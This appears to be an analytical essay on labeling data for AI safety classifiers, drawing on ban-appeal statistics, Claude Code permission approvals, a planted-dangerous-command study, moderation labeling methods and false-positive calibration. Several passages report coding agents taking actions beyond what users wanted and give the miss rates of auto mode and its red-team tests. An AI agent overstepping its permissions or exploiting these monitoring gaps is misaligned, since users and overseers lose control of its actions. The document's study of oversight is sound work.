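Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of accounts that the company banned in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the same figures for the second half of 2024:

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
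| Share of bans appealed | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4% | 11% |
| Share of bans overturned | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than doubled, but we can't tell from these figures whether the bans became less accurate. Anthropic may have become more generous on appeal, or it may have started banning different kinds of accounts. The second explanation is plausible because the number of bans grew so quickly, from 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 to about eight times as many in the next six months.

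These appeals would also make poor training labels for a classifier that judges single messages. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and signing up from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. A successful appeal could mean the company was wrong about a user's location, which is unrelated to what they asked the chatbot. Even when a ban followed several flagged messages, overturning it doesn't show which of them were harmless. The company would have to review the messages separately to get those labels.

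### When users approve almost everything

Approvals seem to make better labels than complaints, because the service asks for them every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has usually asked for permission before running commands on a user's computer. If users read each request carefully, their answers would be an excellent record of which commands are acceptable.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run commands. (An earlier post from the company gave a figure of 93%.) The rate may be high because nearly all the commands are safe, or because users approve them without reading them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they approve commands unread.

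A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired a research vendor to recruit 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what the coding study was measuring. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

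Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that users approve 97% of all commands, and that they approve dangerous ones as often as the testers did. After a user approves a command, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.001 × 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.00089

A command the user approves has about a 1 in 1,120 chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 1 in 1,000 chance before the user answered. A rejection changes the chance more, raising it to about 1 in 220, but nearly all rejected commands would still be safe ones that the user didn't want for some other reason. If a classifier were trained on these answers, 86% of the dangerous commands in its training data would be labeled acceptable.

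Real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But real users may also be less attentive, because the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. Approvals early in a session are probably more reliable as labels than later ones, and a service could give them more weight, although the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

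Users are never asked to approve many commands, so those commands produce no answers to train on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and in most cases the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Training on the remaining answers would therefore leave out the people who find permission requests most annoying.

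Anthropic has now replaced most of these approval requests with a classifier called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The company was testing its own product, and its post gives no false positive rate for this study. Still, the classifier did far better than the users on this test, which is good evidence that users' approvals would have been poor training labels for it.

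### How developers collect their own labels

Since complaints, appeals and approvals all leave large gaps, developers also choose items themselves and have people label them. An early and unusually detailed account comes from Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, who built a moderation classifier at OpenAI. It covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They took a large random sample of the company's traffic, masked personal information, and scored every item with the latest version of the classifier. Then they chose items for labeling in three ways:

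1. They picked some at random, so that part of the data would resemble ordinary traffic.
2. They picked some with high scores, which were likely to be harmful.
3. They picked some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Users supplied the text but not the labels. To see how much the last two methods helped, the researchers ran three rounds of training, each time choosing about 2,000 items from 500,000. With all three methods, about 40% of the chosen items were harmful, compared with 3.4% when they chose only at random. Self-harm rose from 0.09% of the items to 1.85%, or from about 5 examples to 111 in 6,000 labels.

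A harmful item that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter this training set only through the random part. The classifier therefore still influences which of its mistakes it can learn from, though much less than if it learned only from what it blocked.

Some categories had so few real examples that the researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to write more. They also wrote examples to correct particular mistakes. An earlier version of the classifier had labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful, so they created thousands of sentences that applied the same insult to groups of people and to objects such as blankets. This taught the classifier that neither the insult nor the name of a group is hateful on its own. But adding a lot of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

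Labeled examples from real traffic were hard to replace. The researchers scored classifiers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding harmful items without flagging harmless ones. On self-harm in real traffic, a classifier trained on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to only 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labeled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples weren't all about self-harm, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of data, but it suggests that synthetic examples can leave out much of what people really write.

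Auditors also checked the labels. Harmful items were so rare that annotators could have agreed with the auditors almost every time just by calling everything harmless. For each category, the auditors therefore checked 10 items that annotators had labeled harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 0.5. This finds more mistakes for the same effort, but it misses any harmful item that both the annotator and the classifier called harmless.

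Labels have a different role in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a general language model that follows written rules about which actions to block, so the company could build a first version without labeled examples. It used labels mainly to test the classifier and adjust its design. They came from three sources:

| Source | Number of actions | Result |
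| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' ordinary use of Claude Code | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the employee wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The classifier's miss rate was three times as high on the real overreaching actions as on the synthetic ones. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, but a developer who had tested only on synthetic data would probably have been too optimistic. The classifier missed about 9 of the 52 real actions (17%), and with so few actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee refused permission or someone flagged the session later, so the set contains no actions that everybody overlooked.

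Expert testers supply another kind of label. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Apollo had kept back. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo needed to keep some attacks back to check whether the classifier had only learned to recognise the ones Apollo had shared.

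### Measuring false positives on real traffic

False positives are fairly easy to measure before a classifier blocks anything. Meta first runs a new classifier without letting it act and records what it would have done. Human reviewers then check those decisions against current content. No items are hidden at this stage, so people can still see and respond to everything the classifier would have removed. After launch, Meta tracks the number of appeals and how many succeed, and audits random samples of decisions.

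A developer can also calculate an upper limit on false positives without any labels. If a classifier blocks 40 out of 10,000 actions, it has made at most 40 false positives. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.4%.

Choosing a threshold before real traffic arrives is harder. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email classifier that is expected to misclassify 1% of legitimate messages, sending 500 of them a day to analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750. The paper examines conformal calibration, which roughly means setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 999 harmless emails that the classifier hasn't trained on. A new harmless email is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above that threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds only if the new emails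 come from the same mix as the 999, which is unlikely to stay true for long.

Detectors that monitor traffic for changes can provide a warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one with four safety classifiers and reports that it detected the change in 91.5% of 800 tests and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of matching tests where nothing had changed. An alarm indicates that the traffic has changed, but developers still need new labels to find out whether the classifier has become less accurate.

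An average rate can also hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes classifiers that defend a chatbot against attempts to bypass its safeguards, reports false positive rates of 1.5% on general chemistry questions and 26% on a set of much harder ones. If 1% of harmless chemistry questions were the harder kind, the average would still be low, at about 1.75%, but a chemist who asked only hard questions would be wrongly refused about a quarter of the time. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem may be smaller in newer systems.

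Published rates aren't always comparable, because some classifiers can refer an item to a person instead of blocking or passing it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a single test of one system. Its false positive rate was either 11.7% or 1.5%, and it caught either 95% or 0.8% of attacks, depending on how the evaluators counted referrals. Neither pair of figures includes the share of all traffic that the system referred to a reviewer, which was 68.5% and would make it impractical for most services. Developers could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the shares of items that their classifiers block, pass and refer.

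### Self-harm

Self-harm is difficult for all of these methods because it is rare and private, and the person affected may not complain. On a social network, a worried friend can report a post. Meta reviews both user reports and content its software finds, and prioritizes anything that could lead to serious harm offline, including posts about suicide. In a private conversation with a chatbot, no friend can see and report the exchange, and someone in distress who gets a bad answer may close the window without reporting it.

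Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of those prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the service responds to an alert. Showing someone a helpline number by mistake does little harm, but contacting the emergency services by mistake could do a lot, so a service may need different thresholds for different responses.

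If the service tunes its classifier on complaints, people annoyed by an unnecessary helpline message will have more influence than people who needed help and didn't get it. Reviewed samples are a better source of labels, but the reviewers need a clear question to answer. Markov and colleagues labeled text that graphically describes or supports self-harm. That label could flag a novelist who is in no danger and miss a person in danger who writes nothing graphic, so a service that wants to find people who need help can't simply reuse a classifier trained to remove harmful content.

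Meta's figures show how much a label can depend on the action a user complained about. In the first half of 2025, complaints about the removal of Facebook content related to suicide, self-injury and eating disorders succeeded 27% of the time. Complaints succeeded 69% of the time when Meta had only shown suicide and self-injury content to fewer people, which it does even to content that doesn't break its rules. A training set that pooled these two groups would mix labels about whether content should be removed with labels about whether it should be shown to fewer people.

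### Missed harm on random traffic

AI developers publish much less about the harm their classifiers miss in real use than about false positives. Anthropic reports auto mode's miss rates on commands shown to paid testers and on Apollo's attacks, and the earlier post reports them on actions that employees noticed and on synthetic data. The company warns that the 7% of Apollo's attacks that got through "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", which it doesn't publish.

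In a study of real sessions from May and June 2026, a language model judged how much harm had occurred. Among sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The study also included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so neither figure includes harm that those systems missed.

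The number of blocked items limits how many false positives there can be, but it gives almost no information about misses. If a classifier blocks 4,000 requests out of a million, the other 996,000 could include no harmful requests or thousands. If 40 were harmful, then by the rule of 3/n, reviewers would have to read about 75,000 of the passed requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling more heavily from high scores could reduce this cost but works poorly for requests the classifier confidently misjudges. Privacy is another obstacle. Meta, for example, leaves private conversations out of its prevalence figures. An AI company could randomly sample from users who have agreed to let it use their data, as Anthropic did for its flagged sessions. People who misuse a chatbot are probably less likely to agree, so the result would be a rough lower estimate of the harm missed across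 all users.
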